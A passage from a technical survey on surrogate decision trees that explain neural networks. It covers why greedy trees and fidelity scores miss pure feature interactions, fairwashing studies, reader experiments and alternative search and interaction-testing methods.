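The remaining 30 datasets involve neural networks. In 22 of them the network is TabPFN, a transformer pretrained to make predictions from tables. These 22 are the benchmark's closest match to the networks in banking or insurance that people explain with surrogate trees. All 22 have at most 25 features, so Thies and colleagues could run the model on every possible mask and compute the scores exactly. Anyone could use the same outputs to calculate the hierarchy rates for a tabular network without SPEX. The rates would still describe masked versions of single inputs, in which a pure interaction of feature values can appear as an AND.

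The benchmark also includes two artificial functions with known interactions, but these do not test pure interactions either. Each is a sum of AND terms with random weights between −1 and 1. One has 70 features and 30 terms, with up to five features per term. The other has 90 features and ten terms, with up to ten features per term. The first cut on one of an AND's features removes only 3% of the AND's variance if it has five features and 0.1% if it has ten, so the signal from that cut can be weak but is never zero.

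Sums of AND terms can represent a pure interaction, but only if single-feature terms exactly cancel the marginal effects, as in the expansion of $(X_1-0.5)(X_2-0.5)$. Random weights almost never produce this cancellation. A fair test would choose weights that do, or use products of the $z_i$ as Butler and colleagues did.

### Measurements inside language models

The published hierarchy rates appear to cover only DistilBERT and CLIP, both much smaller than current language models. Work on larger models has mostly measured how much features interact, often inside the model rather than at its inputs.

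Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, studied three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters (Gemma-3, Mistral and Llama-3.1). A sparse autoencoder splits a model's activations into many features, of which only a few are active at a time. For each prompt, Ma and colleagues took the 16 most active features, removed random subsets of them and recorded the effect on behaviour such as subject-verb agreement. They then fitted one approximation with single-feature effects and another that also included pair effects.

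Single-feature effects explained most of the variation in many settings. For subject-verb agreement in Mistral, they left a median of about 2% of the variation unexplained. Adding pairwise effects still improved the ranking of feature combinations in all 18 combinations of model and behaviour.

Ma and colleagues found much stronger interactions when they added features to steer a model than when they removed features that were already active. They tested 1,024 combinations of 16 steering features on Llama-3.1, using 1,400 exam questions. Single-feature effects left 64% of the variance unexplained, and adding pairs reduced this to 39%. Part of the remaining 39% is fitting error, because the approximation with pairs estimates 137 coefficients from 512 combinations. The rest involves interactions among three or more features. We can't tell from these percentages whether the interactions are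 pure, because a strong interaction can occur with or without single-feature effects.

The amount of interaction also depends on what counts as a feature. Ma and colleagues described the same part of the activations with randomly rotated axes instead of the autoencoder's features. The unexplained share rose in all 18 combinations, and for subject-verb agreement in Mistral it went from 2% to 12% with no change to the model.

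*Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks* (2026) may show a pure interaction in a language model. In its tasks, three months $A$, $B$ and $C$ determine a quantity $D$ by arithmetic on the yearly cycle, much like addition modulo 12. The paper splits the model's activations into terms that depend on one, two or all three months. The share of the three-way term's Fourier content that depends on $D$ alone was much larger than the 0.8% expected by chance, and it rose sharply around layers 17 and 18.

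As with addition modulo 113, terms that leave out an input cannot represent the answer. The activations contain strong two-way terms, but these follow the differences between pairs of months, and control experiments suggest that they can arise just because the words occur together. For a model that answers such questions correctly, $D$ is a three-way interaction with no one-way or two-way terms, and CART would find no useful first split on any month. Masking would probably not show this, because hiding any one month makes the question unanswerable, so the masked outputs would look like an AND of three features.

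## Whether fidelity scores and readers notice the omission

If a network relies on a pure interaction that the surrogate tree omits, the two should give different outputs. Defenders of surrogates can therefore argue that the tree will have low fidelity and the analyst will discard it, but this holds only if the interaction accounts for a large share of the variance. *How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2019) describes a similar belief, that an explanation closely matching the model will also reflect the model's biases, as the key assumption behind explanation methods that optimise fidelity.

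### What an omission costs in R²

Two of the functions that Blum and colleagues planted give opposite results. Suppose a network computes one of them exactly, with independent features uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Each feature has variance 1/12, so $(x_1-0.5)(x_2-0.5)$ has variance 1/12 × 1/12 = 1/144. The terms are uncorrelated, so their variances add. The table gives the $R^2$ of a surrogate that reproduces every single-feature term perfectly but omits the interaction.

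| | $5(x_1-0.5)(x_2-0.5)+5x_3$ | $10(x_1-0.5)(x_2-0.5)$ plus the sum of $x_3$ to $x_6$ |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the interaction | 25/144 = 0.174 | 100/144 = 0.694 |
| Variance of the single-feature terms | 25/12 = 2.083 | 4/12 = 0.333 |
| Total variance | 2.257 | 1.028 |
| $R^2$ without the interaction | 0.92 | 0.32 |

For the function with four single-feature terms, the defenders are right, because few analysts would accept an $R^2$ of 0.32. A readable tree would score even lower, since its constant leaves only approximate the linear terms. With one cut on each of $x_3$ to $x_6$, its $R^2$ is 0.24.

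The check fails for the other function. A tree that divides $x_3$ into eight equal slices has three levels and an $R^2$ of 0.91, higher than the 0.86 of Hall's credit-card surrogate. Yet the missing term has a large effect on the output for some inputs. At any fixed $x_3$, the network's output is 1.25 above the tree's ideal prediction when $x_1$ and $x_2$ are both 1, and 1.25 below it when one is 1 and the other is 0. This gap of 2.5 is half the entire effect of $x_3$.

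The omission can be even harder to notice when the tree and the network are compared on class labels. If a lender approves everyone who scores above the average of 2.5, a tree with a single cut at $x_3=0.5$ agrees with the network on 94% of applicants.

The same problem appeared in an experiment with a trained network. In *Learning Global Additive Explanations for Neural Nets Using Model Distillation* (2018), Sarah Tan (not the Tan behind the sample-size theorems), Caruana and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers on a function that includes $3x_1$, $x_1x_2$ and several other terms. They then fitted a surrogate made of one curve per feature, which cannot represent any interaction. Its typical error relative to the network was 0.35, which corresponds to an $R^2$ above 0.95 because the term $3x_1$ alone has a variance of 3. The curve for $x_2$ looked the same as for a function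 without the term $x_1x_2$. Both features also have effects of their own in this function, so a tree would have had a better chance of finding this interaction than a pure one.

### Rare combinations

$R^2$ weights every error by how often it occurs, so it is least sensitive to rare combinations. Suppose a lender's data contain two independent warning flags, each present for 5% of applicants. The network adds 36 points to the risk score when both flags are present and subtracts 2 when exactly one is. This is a pure interaction, because applicants with a given flag have the same average score as those without it. Its variance is 3.6. If the other features give the score a standard deviation of 15 points, a surrogate that omits the interaction can have an $R^2$ of 225/228.6 = 0.98, even though its predictions are 36 points too low for the one applicant in 400 who has both flags.

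A lender might care more about those applicants than about the other 399, for example if the 36 points lead to a refusal. Measuring fidelity separately for different groups of inputs can help. *Visual Exploration of Machine Learning Model Behavior with Hierarchical Surrogate Rule Sets* (Yuan, Barr and colleagues, 2022) measures it rule by rule, on the inputs that each rule covers. The equivalent for a tree is to check every leaf. But if the tree has never split on the flags, no leaf isolates the applicants who have both, and the tree's errors on them are averaged with its errors on other applicants. To measure fidelity on those applicants separately, the analyst would already have to suspect that the combination matters.

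### Three different errors

A surrogate tree can mislead by leaving out an interaction, by splitting on a feature that the network ignores, or by leading readers to see an interaction where the network has none. Fidelity scores are even less useful for detecting the last two errors.

When CART cuts on an irrelevant feature by chance and has plenty of queries, the two sides get nearly the same prediction, so the cut hardly changes $R^2$. But it uses up a level of the tree, and a reader may conclude that the feature matters. Refitting the tree on new queries will often reveal the error, because CART will probably choose a different feature. Hall recommends a related check of the tree's stability, which compares its cross-validated error with its training error. Neither check reveals an omitted interaction if every refitted tree omits it too.

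A reader can see an interaction that the network doesn't have, even in a tree that reproduces the network exactly. Suppose a network computes $x_3+x_4$ for two balanced features with values +1 and −1. A tree that reproduces it splits on $x_3$ and then on $x_4$ in both branches.

| Branch | Prediction for $x_4=-1$ | Prediction for $x_4=+1$ | Effect of $x_4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_3=-1$ | −2 | 0 | 2 |
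| $x_3=+1$ | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The effect of $x_4$ is the same in each branch, so the two features don't interact. The rule that Hall and H2O.ai give would still flag a potential interaction, because the features share every path, one directly above the other. A tree can add two effects together only by putting both features on the same path, so features that share a path may or may not interact. To find out, the reader has to compare the effect of the lower feature across the branches.

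Even this comparison can fail when a shallow tree approximates continuous features. Take $2x_3+x_4$, with both features spread evenly between 0 and 1. CART first cuts $x_3$ in the middle. Within each half, $2x_3$ and $x_4$ vary equally, so sampling noise decides which feature is cut next. About half the time, the tree will cut on $x_3$ again in one branch and on $x_4$ in the other. A reader would then conclude that $x_4$ matters only when $x_3$ is high, or only when it is low, although its effect in the network is always the same. This tree has an $R^2$ of 0.75, the same as a tree that cuts on $x_4$ in both branches, so fidelity gives no reason to prefer the second tree, which is easier to interpret correctly.

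### Comparing attributions as well as outputs

Yuan and colleagues describe recent work on "internal fidelity", a stricter test than matching outputs. It compares how much each feature contributes to a prediction in the surrogate and in the model, for instance by Shapley values. This test can expose an omitted pure interaction, but only if it compares contributions separately for each input.

Suppose the network computes $x_1x_2$ for balanced features and the tree contains neither feature. At (+1, +1) the network's output is 1, and each feature has a Shapley value of ½. At (+1, −1) the output is −1, and each feature has a value of −½. Both features always have a value of zero in the tree, so the discrepancy is obvious at every input. But if the analyst averages the values over all inputs with $x_1=+1$, the ½ and the −½ cancel, and the network appears to match the tree.

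Tan, Hooker and colleagues (2023), in *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models*, averaged Shapley values in this way for a network trained on the function with $3x_1$ and $x_1x_2$. The resulting curves for $x_1$ and $x_2$ looked the same as they would without the interaction.

Comparing interaction scores would be a more direct test. In *TN-SHAP-G*, Heidari and Rabusseau (2026) fit a surrogate to a model's outputs on masked versions of a molecule. The surrogate is a network of small tables of numbers, arranged like the molecule, rather than a tree. Across training, a higher $R^2$ on new masks went with more accurate Shapley values and pairwise interaction scores. They therefore recommend $R^2$ as a practical guide to both, but warn that scores for higher-order interactions can be wrong even when the test $R^2$ is high.

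Their error bound helps explain this. If the surrogate is off by at most $\varepsilon$ on every mask, the interaction score for a group of $k$ features is off by at most $2^k\varepsilon$. The score is computed by adding and subtracting $2^k$ outputs, each with its own error, so the permitted error doubles with each extra feature. A high $R^2$ doesn't guarantee a small $\varepsilon$, because $R^2$ measures the average squared error rather than the worst case.

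The choice of masks also greatly affected the accuracy of estimates for three-way interactions. When Heidari and Rabusseau sampled masks uniformly, the cosine similarity between estimated and true scores was only 0.48, where 1 is perfect agreement. It rose to 0.91 when they added masks that differed in just two or three connected atoms.

### Explanations that mislead on purpose

A person who knows the subject might notice that something is missing from a surrogate even if its fidelity is high. Lakkaraju and Bastani ran the best-known test of whether people do. They asked 47 law students which of 37 features a model should use to decide whether to release defendants on bail. The students objected most to race and gender, and most wanted the model to consider previous jail time and previous failures to appear in court. Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a model that used race and gender and ignored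 the other two features. They also built three high-fidelity sets of rules to explain it.

Each of 41 students saw either the model's own rules or one of the explanations and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the student saw | Race and gender | Jail and court history | Fidelity | Would deploy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own rules | shown | absent | 100% | 9.1% |
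| Explanation with all four features | shown | shown | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation with none of the four | absent | absent | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation with only the wanted features | absent | shown | 98.2% | 88% |

Each row had only about ten students, so the percentages are rough, but the contrast is too large to be due to chance. The students had also read a warning that the explanations showed correlations, not causes. Six other students could query the explanations, for instance by asking how the model treats defendants of different races, and only one trusted it.

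The explanations could leave out race and gender without losing fidelity because other features are correlated with them. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that in the extreme case, where two features are always equal, a model that uses one and an explanation that uses the other agree on every input. No other feature can substitute for a pure interaction, because by definition its features are independent of all the others. Omitting it always lowers fidelity, so the $R^2$ check detects this kind of omission better than the kind in the bail study.

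Aïvodji and co-authors studied how far a dishonest company could take such omissions. They call the practice fairwashing, which means creating the false impression that a model respects ethical values. In *Fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) generated lists of if-then rules that minimise

$$(1-\beta)\cdot\text{disagreement}+\beta\cdot\text{unfairness}+\lambda\cdot\text{length}$$

where disagreement is the share of people for whom the rules and the model give different labels, and unfairness is the gap between two groups' rates of positive predictions. A random forest that predicted high incomes had a gap of 0.13 between men and women. The best rule list agreed with the forest on 90.8% of people but had a gap of only 0.058. For a forest that predicted reoffending, the gap between racial groups fell from 0.17 to 0.080, but agreement was just 74.8%, which might make an auditor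 suspicious.

Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, repeated the exercise with neural networks and other models on four datasets. Simple surrogates with less than half the model's unfairness still had fidelity above 81% on the reoffending data and above 90% on the other three. Fidelity was similar for people whose data the company had not used to fit the surrogate. One surrogate agreed with the neural network it was built for on 95% of cases, and with three other models on 93% to 95%. The researchers conclude that auditors cannot rely on fidelity alone. They suggest computing how much unfairness varies among all surrogates that reach a given fidelity, since a wide range means a company can choose the one that looks fairest.

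The bail study and the fairwashing studies concern deliberate omission, whereas CART omits interactions by accident. The fairwashing studies also tested only models, not readers. *When AI Persuades* (2026) continues this line of work and examines adversarial explanations and people's trust in AI-assisted decisions.

### How well people read honest surrogates

In their 2023 paper, Tan and colleagues also tested readers without trying to mislead them. They trained a neural network to predict bike rentals and recruited 50 people who had studied machine learning or were doing a doctorate in a technical field. Each person saw one surrogate of the network. In the main comparison, 24 people saw either a four-level tree or a set of five curves, one for each feature in the tree.

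| Task | Five curves | Four-level tree |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked the top two features correctly | 75% | 58% |
| Ranked all five features correctly | 45% | 0% |
| Mentioned rush hour when describing the effect of the hour | 42% | 0% |
| Calculated how a change in temperature alters the prediction | 33% | 25% |
| Found an error in the data | 33% | 8% |
| Average time | 11.7 minutes | 17.5 minutes |

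When ranking features by importance, 42% of the tree's readers swapped the last two, possibly because they judged importance by position and the less important feature appeared higher in the tree. Much of the difficulty of reading the tree came from its depth. With a two-level tree, every reader correctly calculated the change in the prediction, compared with 14% of those who saw two curves.

None of the questions involved interactions, which the curves cannot represent. The study therefore shows that, at least for tasks that do not depend on interactions, a surrogate that omits them all is more useful to people than a tree that might contain some.

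Bastani and colleagues compared a 31-node tree with a list of rules explaining the same random forest. People answered questions at least as accurately with the tree, although it was much larger, and the difference was statistically significant. The study also checked whether the answers were true. Of four questions about diabetes patients, the tree gave the true answer to all four and the rule list to three, so a person could read the rule list perfectly and still reach a false conclusion.

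These studies measured how well people understand what a surrogate contains. They did not ask anyone to spot a missing interaction. That would be much harder, because a tree that omits an interaction can look exactly like the tree of a network that never learned it. Readers would need outside knowledge to notice the omission. For example, a geneticist who knew that the gene Sxl affects male and female flies in opposite ways might wonder why a tree for fly survival never splits on Sxl.

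### Rudin's objection

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people should stop explaining black-box models for high-stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead. As Tan and colleagues summarize the objection, explanations added afterwards can be unreliable or misleading. For example, a surrogate tree that doesn't fully match the network is wrong about some inputs, and nothing in the tree indicates which. If the tree did match the network on every input, one could use it in place of the network.

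Lakkaraju and Bastani give the usual reply that complex models are typically more accurate, so it is often better to use them and explain them. Hall concedes that explanations can serve as "faulty safeguards for harmful black-boxes" and as tools for fairwashing. Hall recommends using explanations alongside interpretable models, debugging and tests for discrimination, never as the only safeguard.

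How much accuracy a surrogate can lose depends on the data. Tan and colleagues measured how well a neural network and three of its surrogates predicted the true outcomes. The tree surrogate could grow larger than a person can comfortably read.

| Dataset | Network | Tree | Curves | Curves and pairwise interactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bike rentals (error) | 0.38 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.60 |
| Loan risk (error) | 1.91 | 2.66 | 2.35 | 2.13 |
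| Pneumonia (ranking score) | 82.2 | 79.4 | 82.2 | 82.2 |
| Credit (ranking score) | 79.4 | 78.2 | 79.4 | 79.4 |

Lower scores are better for the first two datasets, and higher scores are better for the other two, where the score is the percentage of pairs (one person with the outcome and one without) that the model ranks in the right order.

On the pneumonia and credit data, the curves predicted outcomes as well as the network did. A hospital or lender could have used the curves instead, so Rudin's objection is hard to answer there. On the bike and loan data, the network was clearly more accurate, which supports the reply. But adding pairwise interactions to the curves closed much of the gap on the bike data and half of it on the loan data, so part of the network's advantage comes from effects that a surrogate can miss. The four-level tree in the reader study, the largest that fitted legibly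 on a page, had an error of 1.16 on the bike data, three times the network's.

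## Ways to find the interactions a greedy tree misses

An analyst can't rely on fidelity scores or careful readers to reveal pure interactions, so they have to look for them deliberately. A better search may find a tree that includes the interactions, a different kind of tree may represent them more easily, or the analyst can test the network directly, without a tree. These methods differ in how large an interaction they can detect, how much computation they need, and whether a person can still read the result.

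### Looking ahead before cutting

The first cut of an XOR gives CART no gain because the gain comes one level later. Lookahead includes that later gain when scoring the first cut. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to numerical outputs in *Learned Look-Ahead Splitting Rule for CART*. For every candidate cut, their algorithm grows an ordinary CART tree on each side and measures how much error the whole subtree removes. It keeps the best candidate and repeats the search for the next cut.

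For the earlier network that computes $x_1x_2+0.4x_3+0.3x_4+0.2x_5+0.1x_6$, a four-level CART tree has an $R^2$ of 0.23. After a forced first cut on $x_1$, CART continues with $x_2$, $x_3$ and $x_4$ and reaches 0.96. Lookahead compares these totals, so it starts with $x_1$ or $x_2$. With continuous features it compares thresholds in the same way, which avoids CART's useless cuts near the edges. (Random Split Random Forests use the same principle with random first cuts.)

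Gao and colleagues prove that the lookahead tree's training error is never higher than CART's if both use the same stopping rules and neither prunes. The theorem doesn't cover error on new inputs. According to *LABS* (2026), Murthy and Salzberg found in 1995 that lookahead can make classification trees worse. A search that compares more trees has more chances to fit noise, but this is probably a smaller problem for surrogates, because the analyst can label as many inputs as the search needs.

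The main drawback is the amount of computation. With 100 features and 50 thresholds each, the first cut alone requires fitting 10,000 CART trees. Gao and colleagues therefore also train a model to predict how well CART would do in a cell. Its inputs are the cell's size and depth, each feature's correlation with the output, and the fit of CART trees with one and two levels.

Both versions look only one forced cut ahead. In a parity of three features, a forced cut on $x_1$ leaves $x_2x_3$ or its negative in each cell, so CART again finds no single cut that improves the fit. The version that needs less computation also fails, because every correlation in those cells is zero and the small CART trees explain none of the variation.

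### Searching the top of the tree in full

*Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* (Babbar, McTavish and colleagues, 2025) presents SPLIT, an algorithm that looks further ahead. It tries every combination of cuts in the top levels of the tree and completes each one greedily. It then keeps the best top levels and replaces the greedy parts below them with optimal subtrees. For a parity of $k$ features, the full search has to cover $k-1$ levels, because the greedy search can find the last feature once the tree has split on the others. A faster variant, LicketySPLIT, looks one level ahead at each step.

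The table applies their worst-case formulas to a tree with five levels and 100 yes-or-no features, ignoring constant factors.

| Search | Finds XOR? | Finds parity of three? | Operations per training input |
|---|---|---|---|
| CART | no | no | 500 |
| LicketySPLIT | yes | no | 250,000 |
| SPLIT, top two levels in full | yes | yes | 4 million |
| Full search | yes | yes | 10 billion |

Babbar and colleagues prove that the difference in accuracy can be almost as large as possible. In their example for LicketySPLIT, the label is nearly always the XOR of $x_1$ with the majority vote of one group of features, and in the few remaining cases it is the majority vote of a second group. Only the second group has marginal effects, so a greedy tree makes all its cuts on those features and is right barely more than half the time. LicketySPLIT cuts on $x_1$ first, which gives every feature in the first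 group a marginal effect within each branch, and its accuracy is close to 100%.

On bike rental data from Washington, SPLIT took about 10 seconds to build a five-level tree, while the optimal solver GOSDT took about 1,000 seconds. LicketySPLIT usually took about a second.

### Optimal-tree solvers

GOSDT and similar solvers search over whole trees, but they use bounds to avoid trying each one. If every tree that starts with $x_5$ must have a larger error than a tree already found, the solver can discard them all at once. For numerical outputs, *Optimal Sparse Regression Trees* (2022) gets its bound from clustering. A tree with eight leaves makes at most eight different predictions, so whatever the features are, its error cannot be smaller than that of the best division of the outputs into eight clusters.

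Run times vary widely. In a comparison in *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026), the solver DL8.5 took less than half a second on several small datasets but more than an hour on a gene-sequence dataset called Splice, where CART took 0.02 seconds. Newer solvers also use graphics processors. *An Exact Junction-Tree Extended Formulation for Optimal Classification Trees* (2026) reports tests of one such solver on 44 problems, with trees of four or five levels. Within ten minutes, the solver proved its tree optimal on 31 problems using eight processors, and on 41 when it could also use a graphics processor.

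Someone building a surrogate may want to label millions of inputs, which slows many solvers down. For numerical outputs, *RS-ORT* (2025) describes a solver whose search space does not grow with the number of inputs, although each step still has to process them all. A solver that is stopped early can return an unbalanced tree that is worse than a greedy one, according to *Anytime Optimal Decision Tree Learning with Continuous Features* (2026). Some newer solvers avoid this by starting from the greedy tree and improving it.

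The accuracy that optimal trees gain over greedy ones gives a rough idea of how common strong pure interactions are. Babbar and colleagues cite comparisons in which this gain averaged one to two percentage points and reached ten points on some datasets. Pure interactions can explain only part of it, because optimal trees also choose better thresholds and waste fewer cuts. However, the comparisons used real labels, and a network's outputs may contain interactions that noise hides in those labels.

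Preprocessing can undo the benefit of an optimal search. Many solvers accept only yes-or-no features, so the analyst must first turn a feature such as age into questions such as "over 40?". Babbar and colleagues choose the questions by fitting a boosted ensemble of trees with one cut each, collecting its thresholds and dropping the least important. A sum of one-cut trees cannot represent interactions. If $x_1$ matters only through a pure interaction, cutting on it does not improve the ensemble's fit, and the solver may get no question about $x_1$.

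Babbar and colleagues tested this shortcut on samples of 2,000 examples from four datasets. Using every possible threshold instead, which gave 3,000 to 5,000 questions per dataset, changed the training loss very little. The shortcut therefore seems safe on those four datasets, but it could still fail for a surrogate of a network that computes a pure interaction. Fixed thresholds, such as each feature's quartiles, are safer because they don't depend on marginal effects.

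### Scoring groups of features

A different remedy keeps the step-by-step search but changes the score. Blanc, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Universal guarantees for decision tree induction via a higher-order splitting criterion*, give each feature credit for every small group that contains it:

$$\text{score}(i)=\sum_{S\ni i,\;|S|\le m}(1-\delta)^{|S|}\,c_S^2$$

Here $c_S$ is the Fourier weight of group $S$, $m$ is the largest group size considered, and $\delta$ is a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the credit for larger groups. CART's score for balanced two-valued features is the single term $c_{\{i\}}^2$.

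With $\delta=0.1$, $x_1$ and $x_2$ in the example above each score $0.9^2\times1=0.81$, while $x_3$ scores $0.9\times0.16=0.14$. The tree therefore splits on $x_1$, then $x_2$, then $x_3$ and $x_4$, and gets the $R^2$ of 0.96 without any lookahead. It can also find a parity of three features, as long as $m$ is at least 3.

The drawback of this score is the number of feature groups to check. With 100 features there are 4,950 pairs, 161,700 triples and 75 million groups of five. But if groups can have any size, the stability score that Blanc, Lange and Tan estimate by randomly changing inputs is proportional to this score. An analyst who can query the network can therefore estimate this score without listing the groups.

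The theorem is much weaker than the example. For yes-or-no functions of balanced, independent features, it guarantees an error close to that of the best tree with $s$ leaves, but the tree it guarantees can be huge. With $s=4$ and an extra error of 0.1 allowed, the bound is about $4^{400}$ leaves, ignoring logarithmic factors in the exponent. In practice, an analyst would use the score for pairs and triples of features and stop the tree at a readable depth. Interaction Forests also test pairs, but they average many trees, so they are not readable.

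### Trees with richer tests

Even a perfect search cannot make a large parity readable as an ordinary tree, because parity over eight features already requires 256 leaves. Vidal and Ferry describe decision diagrams, in which branches can merge again. A diagram for eight-feature parity needs only 15 tests, with one track for an odd count so far and one for an even count. Researchers have also developed optimal solvers for these diagrams.

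Oblique trees save space by testing a weighted sum of features at each node. To compute XOR, a tree can test whether $x_1+x_2>1$ and whether $x_1+x_2<-1$. If either is true, the features are equal and the output is 0. Otherwise, the output is 1. Similarly, an oblique tree for a parity of eight features needs nine leaves, one for each possible sum.

Finding good weights is harder than finding a good single-feature cut. Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán, in *Neurosymbolic models based on hybrids of convolutional neural networks and decision trees*, explain a method called tree alternating optimization:

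1. Fix the shape of the tree and start with random weights.
2. At each node, work out for every input that reaches it which branch would give the smaller error, with the rest of the tree held fixed.
3. Fit new weights that send as many inputs as possible to their better branch, with a penalty that sets most weights to zero.
4. Update the leaf predictions, and work through the tree from the bottom level to the top.
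5. Repeat, and remove any node whose weights have all become zero.

Unlike CART, this method revises the first cut after it has built the lower levels, so it can keep a cut that the lower cuts make useful. If the method accepts only changes that help, the penalised error never rises. But it can still end with a poor tree, so it is not guaranteed to include a given pure interaction.

Hada, Carreira-Perpiñán and Zharmagambetov (2024), in *Sparse Oblique Decision Trees*, used this method to imitate the final layers of VGG16, an image classifier, on 16 types of image. The tree's features were the 8,192 outputs of the network's last convolutional layer.

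| Model | Nodes | Features used | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | – | 8,192 | 6.79% |
| Larger tree | 39 | 1,366 | 7.90% |
| Smaller tree | 31 | 408 | 9.56% |

Both trees fit on a page, but their tests are not simple. The larger tree has 19 tests, which use about 72 features each on average, or more if tests share features. These features are internal to the network, so the tree shows how they determine the class but not which parts of the image interact.

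### Converting the network exactly

We can turn a network with ReLU units into a tree that matches it on every input. For each combination of on and off units, the network's output is a linear function of the inputs. The tree tests whether each unit is on, one at a time, starting with the first layer, and each leaf holds the linear function for one combination.

The small network that adds $\max(0,x_1+x_2)$ and $\max(0,-x_1-x_2)$ computes a reversed and rescaled XOR. Its tree first tests whether $x_1+x_2>0$ and then whether $-x_1-x_2>0$, and its leaves hold $x_1+x_2$, $-x_1-x_2$ and 0. The tree misses no interactions because it does not depend on samples or gains.

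*Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (Monke, Fresz and colleagues, 2025) extends this conversion to convolutional and recurrent networks. Its algorithm, RENTT, reduces the time and memory the conversion needs. Activation functions that are not piecewise linear require an approximation.

The obstacle is the tree's size, because every hidden unit can double the number of leaves, although many combinations of on and off are impossible. A single hidden layer of 100 units with ten inputs can produce up to about 19 trillion leaves. Monke and colleagues acknowledge that the trees may be too complex to understand and that image networks can still be too large to convert. They therefore use the tree to calculate each feature's importance instead of showing it to people. This gives the importance scores an exact basis, but a list of single-feature scores does not show which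 features work together.

### Splitting where a feature's effect changes

Herbinger, Bischl and Casalicchio's REPID (2022) builds a tree to describe how the effect of one feature, $x_1$, varies with the others. For each input, it draws a curve of the network's output as $x_1$ moves over its range and the other features stay fixed. It then shifts each curve to an average of zero, so that the curves differ only in shape. If $x_1$ interacts with no other feature, all the curves coincide. Otherwise, REPID cuts on whichever other feature makes the curves within each cell most alike.

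For the planted function that adds $x_3$, $x_4$, $x_5$ and $x_6$ to $10(x_1-0.5)(x_2-0.5)$, the curves are straight lines with slope $10(x_2-0.5)$, which ranges from −5 to 5. Their average is flat, which is why CART misses the interaction. A cut at $x_2=0.5$ removes 75% of the variation between curves, while a cut on $x_3$ removes none, so REPID finds the pure interaction at the first cut.

It has the same limit as trees with linear leaves. In a parity of three features, the slope for $x_1$ is $x_2x_3$. After a cut on $x_2$, each cell still contains equal numbers of rising and falling curves, so the cut has no gain. *CLARITree* (Wang, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) describes one way to overcome this limit, which is to combine linear leaves with one-step lookahead. If the algorithm forces a cut on $x_1$, an ordinary cut on $x_2$ leaves $x_3$ or $-x_3$, which a linear leaf fits exactly. On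 a synthetic example, CLARITree's test $R^2$ was 0.97, compared with 0.88 for a greedy tree.

REPID needs a separate tree for each feature of interest. GADGET, a later method by Herbinger and other co-authors, builds one tree for several features by summing the variation in their curves. The trees can be small, but they are harder to use than a normal surrogate because each leaf contains a set of curves instead of a prediction.

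### Testing pairs of features directly

An analyst can also look for interactions without fitting anything. Choose two values $a$ and $a'$ for one feature and two values $b$ and $b'$ for another, hold all the other features at some background point, and run the network on the four combinations. The second difference is

$$D=f(a,b)-f(a',b)-f(a,b')+f(a',b')$$

The first two terms give the effect of changing the first feature when the second is $b$, and the last two subtract the effect of the same change when the second is $b'$. If the features don't interact, the two effects are equal and $D$ is zero. Effects that involve only one of the two features, or neither, cancel.

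Take the same planted function, $10(x_1-0.5)(x_2-0.5)$ plus the sum of $x_3$ to $x_6$, and move $x_1$ and $x_2$ between 0 and 1. The product is 2.5 when they are equal and −2.5 when they differ, so

$$D=2.5-(-2.5)-(-2.5)+2.5=10$$

at every background point. For $x_3$ and $x_4$, $D=2-1-1+0=0$.

The test also works for rare combinations, which barely affect $R^2$, because the analyst sets both features directly instead of relying on cases where they occur together. In the earlier lending example, two warning flags add 36 points together but each subtracts 2 alone, so the second difference is 36 + 2 + 2 + 0 = 40 points at every background point.

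### Why to average squares

One background point is not enough when a third feature is involved. For two-valued features, the second difference of features $i$ and $j$ is

$$D_{ij}=4\sum_{S\ni i,j}c_S\prod_{k\in S\setminus\{i,j\}}x_k$$

In the parity $x_1x_2x_3$, this gives $D_{12}=4x_3$, which is +4 at half of the background points and −4 at the other half. The average is zero, so the interaction disappears, just as marginal effects do in CART. Averaging the squares instead gives 16. In general, the average of the squares equals 16 times the sum of $c_S^2$ over all groups $S$ that contain both features, so the terms cannot cancel and interactions among any number of features contribute.

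With 100 features there are 4,950 pairs. Testing each pair with four queries at each of 100 background points takes 4,950 × 4 × 100 = 1.98 million queries. If $a$ and $b$ are the background point's own values, many of these queries are duplicates. Without the duplicates, each point needs one query with no features changed, 100 with one changed and 4,950 with two changed, or about 505,000 queries across all 100 points.

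For 1,000 features, testing every pair would take about 200 million queries without this saving. Moving whole blocks of features at once can take fewer queries. A non-zero second difference between two blocks means some feature in one interacts with some feature in the other. The analyst can halve the blocks repeatedly to find the pair, though this saves few queries if many pairs interact.

The test can miss interactions. In an AND of ten features, a given pair has an effect only when the other eight are active, which happens at one background point in 256. With 100 points, the test misses that pair about two thirds of the time. For continuous features, the test can also miss an interaction because of the values chosen. For example, $\cos(2\pi x_1)\cos(2\pi x_2)$ has the same value at all four corners of the unit square, so moving between 0 and 1 gives $D=0$. Using random pairs of values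 avoids this problem.

A non-zero result also needs interpretation. Suppose a network computes $2+x_3+x_4$ and converts the sum into a probability with the logistic function. The second difference of the probabilities is −0.28, even though the features simply add up before the conversion. The analyst should therefore test the same kind of output that the surrogate predicts. Changing two features can also create an input that never occurs, such as a 19-year-old with 30 years of employment, and an interaction there matters little.

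### Two alternatives to second differences

Neural interaction detection, which Tsang, Cheng and Liu introduced in 2018, uses the network's weights and needs no queries. For each unit in the first hidden layer, it takes the smaller of the two features' absolute weights and multiplies it by a measure of the unit's influence on the output. It then adds up the results. In the small XOR network, $x_1$ and $x_2$ have weights of size 1 in both units, so the pair's score is 2.

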